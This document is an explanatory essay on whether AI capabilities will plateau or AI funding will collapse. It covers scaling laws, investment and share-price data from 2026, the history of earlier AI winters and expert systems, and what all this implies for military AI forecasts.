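# Will AI Progress Stall or AI Funding Collapse? The Evidence, and What It Means for Forecasts of Military AI

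## What exactly is predicted to stall or collapse?

The stagnation hypothesis is the view that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will soon level off, that funding for AI will collapse, or both. After periods of enthusiasm, funding for AI and interest in it both shrank for years in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Researchers call such a period an AI winter. People who expect another one usually argue that current methods are nearing their limits. They also tend to think that AI is a bubble, meaning that prices and investment are far higher than later earnings can justify.

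The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters until its predictions improve. Both training a model and answering users' questions take computing power, or compute. For more than a decade, developers have improved models largely by using more parameters, data and compute. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training compute. They describe past data and may not continue to hold. Even if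 they do, smaller prediction errors may not keep making models more useful. Since 2024 developers have also built reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering and so need more compute for each answer.

The cost of the compute for training a frontier model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a rate that would multiply it about 170-fold in five years. The biggest spenders on the data centres that house the chips are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in late October 2026. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's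 filing with the US securities regulator.

Spending on long-lived assets like these, known as capital expenditure, has grown very quickly. In autumn 2025, Goldman Sachs projected that the five biggest US spenders would spend $736 billion across 2025 and 2026. Four companies now plan to spend more than $740 billion in 2026 alone, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Some of the money is borrowed. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, estimates AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion.

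Armed forces have a stake in this because they buy much of their AI from civilian companies, which depend on the same models, chips and cloud services as everyone else. They also plan equipment many years ahead. A defence ministry that expects software to sort intelligence or steer aircraft in 2035 is making two assumptions, either of which could fail while the other holds: that models will be capable enough by then, and that somebody will still be paying to develop and run them.

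### Three claims and what would refute them

Writers often conflate three claims: that AI capabilities will level off, that AI share prices will fall, and that yearly investment in AI will fall. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) moves quickly from the unreliability of language models to the scarcity of profits. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) calls the autumn's plunge in AI-related shares "a good beginning". These outcomes may well affect one another, but each claim needs to be tested separately.

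A plateau is a period of years in which the abilities of the best AI systems barely improve. Hobbs and colleagues quantify this in a scenario they call Progress Stalls. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate (here, more than half the time). In their scenario, the horizon levels off at double its 2025 value and is still there in mid-2030. That is about four hours for software engineering tasks and three minutes for using a computer to reach a specific goal.

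The software horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, the horizon would double about eight times in the period in which the stall allows one doubling. Much of what people call a slowdown would fall between the two. In the same paper's Progress Slows scenario, models can do two-day software tasks by 2030. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a similar case called Slow Burn. Neither scenario is a plateau, though investors might be very unhappy with either.

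A claimed plateau can therefore be tested by recording the time horizon of the best systems on the date it supposedly began. If the horizon more than doubles over the next four or five years, the claim was wrong. The starting date matters because someone who announces a plateau in 2027 is making a different prediction from someone who announced one in 2025, and should not get credit for the earlier prediction. The choice of tasks to measure also matters. Hobbs and colleagues sketch a variant of their stall in which models get better at coding and mathematics while most other abilities stay where they are. To an army that wants robots for rough ground, this would look much like a complete halt.

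The claim that share prices will fall is the easiest to check, and it has already come true for Nvidia. A fall of 20% from a recent peak conventionally counts as a bear market. Prokerala's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026) reported that Nvidia closed on November 9, 2026 at 26.6% below its peak. By early December, Huxiu put the loss at 46% in seven weeks.

For investment, the threshold is a funding collapse, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly worldwide investment in AI. Even the decline after 2021 did not meet it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts corporate investment at $360.7 billion in 2021, $253.3 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. It fell by 30% and then 21%, or 44% over the two years. Acquisitions account for about $93 billion of the $160 billion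 drop, and an acquisition mostly changes who owns an existing company. By 2025 the total had reached $581.7 billion.

The result of this test can depend on the baseline and on what the figures include. Two successive annual falls of 30% would cut investment by just over half without either year meeting the threshold, so it makes more sense to measure from the peak year than from the year before. The slump of 2021 to 2023 falls short on either measure. Stanford HAI counts acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and share offerings, but not the data centres that hyperscalers build from their own budgets. Four companies' spending plans for 2026 exceed the Stanford total for 2025. If hyperscalers halved their building programmes, the Stanford total might hardly change. Anyone forecasting a collapse should therefore specify which of the two sums will halve, or apply the test to both.

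The claim also has to concern AI as a whole, since funding often falls sharply in parts of the field. Huxiu sorted funding into themes such as computer vision and self-driving cars and compared each year with the one before. In 14 of 84 comparisons, a theme lost more than half its funding. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021 but $1.7 billion in 2023, when the money had mostly gone to other kinds of AI. They then raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Total private investment in AI has not halved in any year since 2013.

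### Why a falling share price is not an AI winter

A share price is what investors pay one another for part of an existing company, so a fall makes shareholders poorer without immediately cutting any data centre's budget or taking chips from any laboratory. While shares in Nvidia, the main chip supplier, were falling steeply, the company reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier, and expected about $130 billion for the next quarter. Global Rift recounts that during the same few weeks, Anthropic, an AI developer and one of the industry's biggest users of compute, raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial share offering in history.

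Some of the reasons for the fall had little to do with what AI can do or earn. Prokerala mentions growing scrutiny of Nvidia's chief executive. When the shares lost another 7.6% on December 4, The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed the drop to a report that Nvidia was delaying its quarterly filing and to worries about OpenAI's revenue targets. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), investors were also asking whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the chips and data centres, a question that does bear on future funding. Most other US shares rose that day.

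Nvidia's sales figures are less reassuring than they look, because the quarter closed on October 25, before much of the fall in share prices, and customers order chips well ahead. The forecast of $130 billion is more relevant, though it comes from Nvidia itself and covers only one quarter. Falling share prices can eventually reduce investment: a company that sells new shares gets less for them, lenders grow cautious, and boards start to question building plans. If that happens, the drop will appear in yearly investment figures. An AI winter would require the drop to last for years and interest in the field to fade as well. In the winter of the late 1980s and early 1990s, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, by Huxiu's count. Seven weeks of share prices are very weak evidence that another winter is coming.

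### A plateau without a collapse, and a collapse without a plateau

With share prices set aside, a plateau and a funding collapse remain, and there are four ways to combine them.

| | Funding holds up | Funding collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities keep rising** | 2025: investment more than doubled and models kept improving. | Nearest case, 2021–23: investment fell 44%, short of a collapse, while OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. |
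| **Capabilities plateau** | Airliners after 1960: speed stuck near 500 knots, yet airlines went on buying aircraft. | Late 1980s: AI products disappointed, and both money and people left. |

Hobbs and colleagues use the airliner comparison for the technical side of the stall they describe, but it also applies to the money. Air travel became a far larger business after aircraft stopped getting faster, because there was so much left to do with the speed already available. AI companies could likewise spend heavily for years on fitting existing models into offices, factories and headquarters. Hobbs and colleagues say that a technical stall could coincide with high investment, or that a steep drop in investment could cause the stall.

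The Stanford figures contain no complete example of funding collapsing while capabilities rise, though 2021 to 2023 comes closest. Marcus argues that developers use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead and price wars wipe out profits. If he is right, investors could lose their money even as the models they funded get better and cheaper every year.

When AI progress stalls and funding collapses, one may cause the other. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes one called Plateau, in which a shortage of training data limits progress and American investment stalls. The scenario belongs near the bottom right of the table, although a stall in investment is milder than a halving.

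### The full argument, premise by premise

Put together at full strength, the case for stagnation has five premises. The question after each one is the question that tests it.

1. AI has moved in cycles: hopes ran ahead of results, funders lost patience, and the field shrank for years. *What happened in the earlier AI winters?*
2. The present method, which is to train ever larger models on more data with more compute and then train them to reason, is close to its limits. *Why might present methods stop improving?* and *What do measurements of AI capability show?*
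3. Companies are spending more on AI than it will earn them. *Can the investment pay for itself?*
4. Investors, lenders and boards will therefore withdraw their money, enough to cut yearly investment by half or more. *What could make AI funding collapse, and has it begun?*
5. With less money developers will have less compute, and progress will slow or stop. *How much would progress slow if funding fell?*

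The premises depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. Even if the present method has plenty of room left to improve, spending could outrun revenue, investors could withdraw, and progress could slow for lack of compute. Even if the spending pays for itself, a technical limit would produce a plateau with funding intact. Past cycles don't prove that there will be a funding collapse or a technical limit, and they make either more plausible only to the extent that they resemble the current one.

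Marcus grants that models may be improving but argues that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested, so his own version does not depend on a plateau. The technical premise becomes a comparison between the speed of progress and the amount invested, and a year of strong progress does not refute it if investment has grown faster. This version is harder to test than a claim that progress has stopped, and probably closer to what worries investors.

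Any conclusion about armed forces also assumes that military AI rises and falls with civilian AI. The 1980s provide a historical test of this assumption because the Pentagon was then a major funder of AI research. Whether it holds today depends on how far armed forces could keep using and paying for the models they already have.

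## What happened in the earlier AI winters?

Standard histories of AI count two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and one from about 1987 to 2000. The claim that AI moves in cycles rests mainly on these two cases. The second winter is well documented, but the first is doubtful, even though several important funders cut AI research around that time.

### How machine translation lost its funders

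In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen selected Russian sentences into readable English. Over the next decade, the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, a civilian research funder, paid for work on machine translation, mostly because they wanted to read Soviet science. In 1964, at these agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess progress. The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

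The committee cited a test in which people read Russian physics papers in translation. Readers of the computer's raw output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editors could fix the output, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for work by outside translators. There was no shortage of translators either. About 500 had registered for work with the government employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

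ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at $19.8 million over about ten years, 60% of it from the Defense Department. Hutchins (1996) argues that US research on machine translation received closer to $12 million to $13 million, because the larger figure included computer equipment, loosely related linguistics and ALPAC's own budget.

The committee wanted the agencies to support linguistics as a science, and its chairman suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational work. But the committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation, which the agencies had been funding. According to Hutchins, substantial US funding for machine translation then ended for about twenty years.

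Some funding had ended before the committee reported. Georgetown's project had received nothing since 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Air Force support fell from $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, though it had been even lower in 1962. Other projects outlasted the report. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and researchers in Europe and Japan also carried on. Hutchins also thinks the committee was unfair to compare the polished sentences of 1954 with the output of general-purpose systems, some still experimental, working on text that nobody had prepared for them, though he agrees that these systems translated poorly.

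### The cuts of the early 1970s

Most other AI research in the United States depended on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that ARPA reportedly outspent all other funders of AI combined. The agency gave the largest share to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, and did not require formal competition or specific results.

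Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which required the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose and so ruled out undirected basic research. Haigh, however, dates the law that imposed this restriction to 1973. He traces it to the Vietnam War, when legislators worried that the armed forces were gaining too much power over universities. The restriction wasn't specific to AI, so it would probably have hurt AI laboratories even if their results had been excellent.

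Disappointing results made things worse. ARPA had hoped for a system that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced one that recognised English only when the words came in a particular order. By 1974, AI projects were struggling to find money.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. He described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed attempts to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected this middle ground between the two to be empty within 25 years.

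One of his objections concerned the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and a hundred billion billion possible twenty-step plans. A method that solves a toy problem can therefore run out of time on a real one. The Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy replied that the field had known about this from the beginning.

McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, says the council wanted the report to help it decide on requests for AI funding, while Haigh says the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. British AI research shrank to a few universities and did not revive on a large scale until 1983.

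### Haigh's case against a first winter

These cuts were real, but Haigh argues that they did not amount to a winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what would have been the winter's worst years, it had 3,500. Membership of the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

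He argues that the traditional story reflects the experience of the people who told it. The cuts hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and the people who worked there were the most likely to give keynote speeches and publish memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never had a large ARPA contract.

Joining a society is cheap, so these figures can't show that funding held up. A laboratory could lose a contract worth millions in the same year that hundreds of people joined SIGART. The figures do show that interest grew, and an AI winter requires both interest and funding to shrink. By that definition, the 1970s were not an AI winter, because the field grew while a few institutions had their funding severely cut.

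### How expert systems worked

Haigh has no such doubts about the late 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), he describes the period that followed as the "real" AI winter. The boom before it was built on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement.

An expert system consists of a set of rules and an inference engine that applies them. XCON, one of the best-known examples, worked out how to configure computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first release had 480 rules. A simplified rule might be "If the order includes a disk drive and no controller for it, add a controller." XCON used forward chaining, in which the engine finds a rule whose conditions match the facts about the order, applies it, adds the result to those facts and repeats until no rule applies. Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, used backward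 chaining. It started from a possible diagnosis, looked for rules that would support it and checked whether the facts met those rules' conditions.

A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules from their answers, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had produced it. Because the engine that applied the rules was separate from them, companies could also sell it without rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own expertise.

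DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and large companies such as General Motors and Texas Instruments built systems for their own use. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that investment reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments also invested, largely because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Britain started its Alvey programme, and DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative.

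### The warning of 1984

The term "AI winter" comes from a discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case five years ahead in which DARPA's programme would fail, Japan would give up, every start-up would go under and large companies would lose interest. Then, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

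His Yale colleague Roger Schank explained how this might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people to staff them, which meant many recruits had little background in the field. The groups would produce less than their employers expected. Executives would then complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and government money would dry up too. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official on the panel, was less worried, as he thought government funding, once started, would probably continue for some time.

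McDermott and Schank had identified the main weaknesses at the height of the boom. McDermott still considered his collapse scenario unlikely, but much of it had come true by the early 1990s. This is a reason to be modest about how well anyone can judge the odds of a collapse during a boom, whether they think it likely or unlikely.

### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They lacked common sense, so they couldn't fall back on general knowledge in an unusual case as a human specialist can. They also handled uncertainty badly and couldn't learn from experience. Somebody had to rewrite their rules whenever products, regulations or medical practice changed.

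That made the systems expensive to keep. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh. DEC could presumably afford them if the savings were anything like $40 million a year, but few other companies could. Many had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed AI specialists, who were also scarce, to maintain it. Empty shells sold badly because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, which a shell didn't contain.

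Even a system that worked might save little. Senator gives the example of medicine, where diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it didn't help doctors much.

Hype alone doesn't explain why expert systems failed. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began with disputed ideas, produced impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. But database companies thrived because customers could use their products without recruiting a team of specialists to keep them running, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

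The market for specialized AI hardware collapsed separately, in 1987. AI researchers in the US wrote most of their programs in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold workstations, known as Lisp machines, with processors designed to run it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and improved faster. They could soon run the same programs at much lower cost, so AI researchers got cheaper computers even as the makers of Lisp machines lost their business.

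Government support shrank in the same period, as DARPA scaled back its programme and turned towards high-performance computing. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. The slump was probably not worldwide. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

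### Research under other names

McDermott was right about the changing names. Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that companies kept automating decisions with coded rules during the 1990s but called it "business logic". Much of the most important research had never been called AI, or no longer was.

IBM's speech recognition researchers, for example, calculated how often one word follows another in a large body of text and used those probabilities, rather than hand-written rules of grammar, to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied the same approach to machine translation,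 which ALPAC had considered unpromising.

Neural networks, the layered networks of adjustable numbers behind today's AI models, also advanced during the winter. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers by passing errors backwards through them. By 1996 banks were using neural networks to read cheques. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won a major image-recognition contest, and investors came back.

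During the winter, the method that had attracted most of the money reached its limits, but other methods kept improving with much less funding. Those methods needed far more data and compute than researchers had in 1986, and 26 years passed between the 1986 paper and AlexNet. More money might have shortened the wait, but nobody can say by how much.

### The comparison with language models

Senator's paper for the 2026 AAAI conference compares the expert systems boom with the present one, partly by counting paper titles. One title at the AAAI conference mentioned large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in 2022. Two did in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Eight titles at the 1980 conference included "expert" or "expert system", and nine did in 1982. The early conferences were much smaller, so these totals exaggerate the difference. They also measure researchers' interest, which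 may have little to do with what customers will pay for.

His figures for working systems are more revealing, because they show that organisations were still putting expert systems to use years after the boom had ended. In 1989 AAAI started a separate conference that accepted only applications already in use. The word "expert" appeared in six of its 30 titles that year, eight of 21 in 1991 and four of 18 in 1996. By then the phrase "expert system" had disappeared from titles at the main research conference.

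Senator sees expert systems and language models as ways of capturing knowledge and making it available. Both booms brought extravagant claims, specialised hardware and disappointing trials. He cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But a language model learns from text on the internet, so nobody has to interview experts and write rules, which was the biggest cost of building expert systems in the 1980s. Its errors are harder to trace, though, because its knowledge is spread across a huge number of parameters.

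The hardware business is also different. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, whereas AI chips now come from some of the richest companies in the world and work alongside other computing equipment. A general-purpose machine with a larger market could easily overtake Symbolics, which made Lisp machines. Nvidia seems less vulnerable to this, and a cheaper rival chip would hurt its shareholders more than it would hurt AI.

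Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment:** expectations go unmet, research money dries up, companies cancel projects and people avoid the term AI. He thinks this is what happened to expert systems.
- **Realism:** the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

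He hopes for a slow deflation and considers it the most likely path, but he doesn't give probabilities or dates. His categories also don't separate the technology's success from investors' returns. He counts the internet as an explosion "with growing pains", yet many people who invested in internet companies in the late 1990s lost heavily, so an explosion in his sense can include a financial crash.

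### Do two winters make a cycle?

The argument from cycles is that earlier AI booms ended in winters, so this one will too. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of how much two cases can support that conclusion. It estimates the chance that something will happen again by adding one to the number of times it has happened, adding two to the number of opportunities, and dividing the first sum by the second. If both earlier booms ended in winters, the chance that this one will is three in four. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, only one of them did, and the chance is one in two. Reclassifying one episode changes the estimate this much because there are only two cases.

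Those figures also concern whether a winter will ever come, while a forecast needs the chance of one within a set period. On the standard dates, AI spent about 51 of the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 outside a winter, and two winters began in that time. At that rate, the chance of another starting within four years is about 15%, or about 7% if only the second winter counts. This assumes the risk is the same every year, which can't be quite right, but it is a sensible starting point before considering present conditions. In 2014, 2018 or 2022, someone could have argued from past cycles that a winter was coming, and would have been wrong each time about the years that followed.

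Counting smaller slumps, such as those in machine translation and speech recognition, would provide more cases. But a consistent count would also have to include recent ones, such as the slump in self-driving cars after 2021, which did not turn into a winter for AI as a whole.

The earlier AI winters are more useful as evidence of the conditions that made AI funding fragile, some of which exist today.

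| | Main funders | Did products earn money? | What cut the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine translation, to 1966** | Three US agencies | Hardly any | Poor results, confirmed by ALPAC |
| **AI laboratories, early 1970s** | ARPA; in Britain, a research council | Hardly any | New rules on military research, Lighthill's review and missed promises |
| **Expert systems, 1980s** | Companies, investors and governments | Yes, but upkeep was too costly for most customers | Disappointed customers, cheaper workstations and government cuts |
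| **AI in 2026** | Hyperscalers, investors and lenders | Yes, on a large scale | No general cut so far |

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable when governments changed their minds: it was concentrated in a few laboratories, it needed expensive computers and it had almost nothing to sell. AI is again concentrated and dependent on expensive computers. A few hyperscalers account for so much of the spending that their boards could cut far more AI investment than ARPA ever controlled. But AI companies now have products that people use and pay for. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) contrasts twentieth-century AI, which governments funded and few people used outside laboratories, with today's AI, which investors fund and the big technology companies use throughout their services.

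Revenue gives some protection against a funding collapse, but expert systems also had paying customers in the 1980s, and DEC's savings from them were probably real. The industry failed because most buyers found that the systems cost more to maintain than they were worth. Customers could likewise try today's AI, add up the full cost, including the cost of checking for mistakes, and cut back.

A working system could satisfy ARPA, but shareholders also need it to earn enough to justify the price they paid for their shares. Haigh expects them to be disappointed even if generative AI lives up to its promise, as investors in railways and the early internet were.

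## Why might present methods stop improving?

Expert systems stalled for reasons their builders could identify, such as brittle rules and the cost of keeping them up to date. People who expect language models to stall also make specific arguments: that extra compute yields ever smaller improvements, that developers are running out of text, that newer training methods are too inefficient to scale up much further, that language models lack some essential ability, and that the world can't supply enough chips and electricity. These arguments are largely independent, so each needs its own answer.

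Most of the reasons present methods might stop improving concern one of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn pretrained models into reasoning models.

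### Diminishing returns

Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a scaling law is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its simplest form is L = aC^(-α), where C is the training compute, a is a constant, and L is the reducible error, the part of the prediction error that better training could remove. The exponent α determines how fast the error falls as compute increases.

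OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that error falls in proportion to compute^(-α), with α about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, since 10^(-0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By the estimates he cites, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Developers also use four times as much compute each year, so "effective compute" grows twelvefold. But at α = 0.05, a twelvefold increase reduces the error by only about 12%. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have already halved the error once with a millionfold increase and could conceivably do it again, but after that "probably it's game over".

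Ord doesn't think scaling was a mistake. A small improvement in prediction error, which is a technical measure, could be worth a lot of money. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n, so the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). With a 1% error rate per step, that number is about 69. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises it to about 138. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look trivial, raising the score from 99% to 99.5%.

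"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" reports a test that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between -99 and 99. At every turn it received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this test, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink.

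The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple, because models became less accurate as the task went on. This was partly because their earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the researchers planted errors in the record of previous turns, accuracy fell further. Reasoning models were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. In a version that required many steps in a single answer, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning first, failed at four.

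This is a good answer to anyone who infers a plateau from flattening test scores, but it omits how much compute it takes to reduce the error rate per step. If that rate followed the same scaling law as prediction error, each doubling of task length would also take a million times the compute. In fact, the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months, while effective compute grew roughly fourfold in each of those periods. The error per step must therefore have fallen much faster than the scaling law predicts. Reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference, so the strength of this answer depends on how much more developers can gain from reasoning.

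### The slowdown reports and GPT-5

Late in 2024, several news organisations reported that AI developers were getting less than they had hoped from their largest training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 but disappointed many users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

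OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus called it "underwhelming" and pointed out that it still hallucinated, meaning that it stated falsehoods as fact. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. People who already thought that scaling had failed saw this as an admission that it had.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a different explanation. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training stays at $2 million. Applying those methods to a model as large as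 GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more problems for the model to train on, and OpenAI was in a hurry because competitors were catching up.

Epoch expected the shift to be temporary, because spending on the later stage was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive said it was trained on 100,000 of the company's chips, with plans for four times as many. That fits the prediction, though we can't calculate the total compute from the number of chips without knowing how long they ran.

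Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post proposes comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values are better. The values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and the last column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

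| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% |
| **Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics** | 0.76 | 47% |
| **Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities** | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

If the exponent of 0.05 held for this data, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the effective compute. The practical difference was enormous, even though the model guessed the next token only seven percentage points better.

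The improvement was also uneven over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post from the independent evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although almost three years separated them.

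The 2024 reports of a plateau in pretraining were largely right about OpenAI. They were a poor guide to AI progress overall, because reasoning models improved rapidly in the same years and pretraining then recovered. Anyone who treated the plateau as a permanent limit would have been wrong within about eighteen months.

The size of the acceleration is in some doubt. OpenAI used a small set of code from its own software, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute or used more of it.

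### A shortage of text

More compute is of limited use without more data. The standard recipe is to increase a model's size and its training data at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Epoch AI estimates that compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the demand for text would more than double every year, faster than people write new text. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch projection that the stock of high-quality text, about 300 trillion tokens, will run out between 2026 and 2032.

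Developers can stretch the supply of text by reusing it, and small experiments suggest that a model keeps learning usefully from about four or five passes through the same text. They can also choose better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of the compute that Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4, so the ratio between the two gains could be quite different for frontier models. Runs that small also use little text, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when good data runs out.

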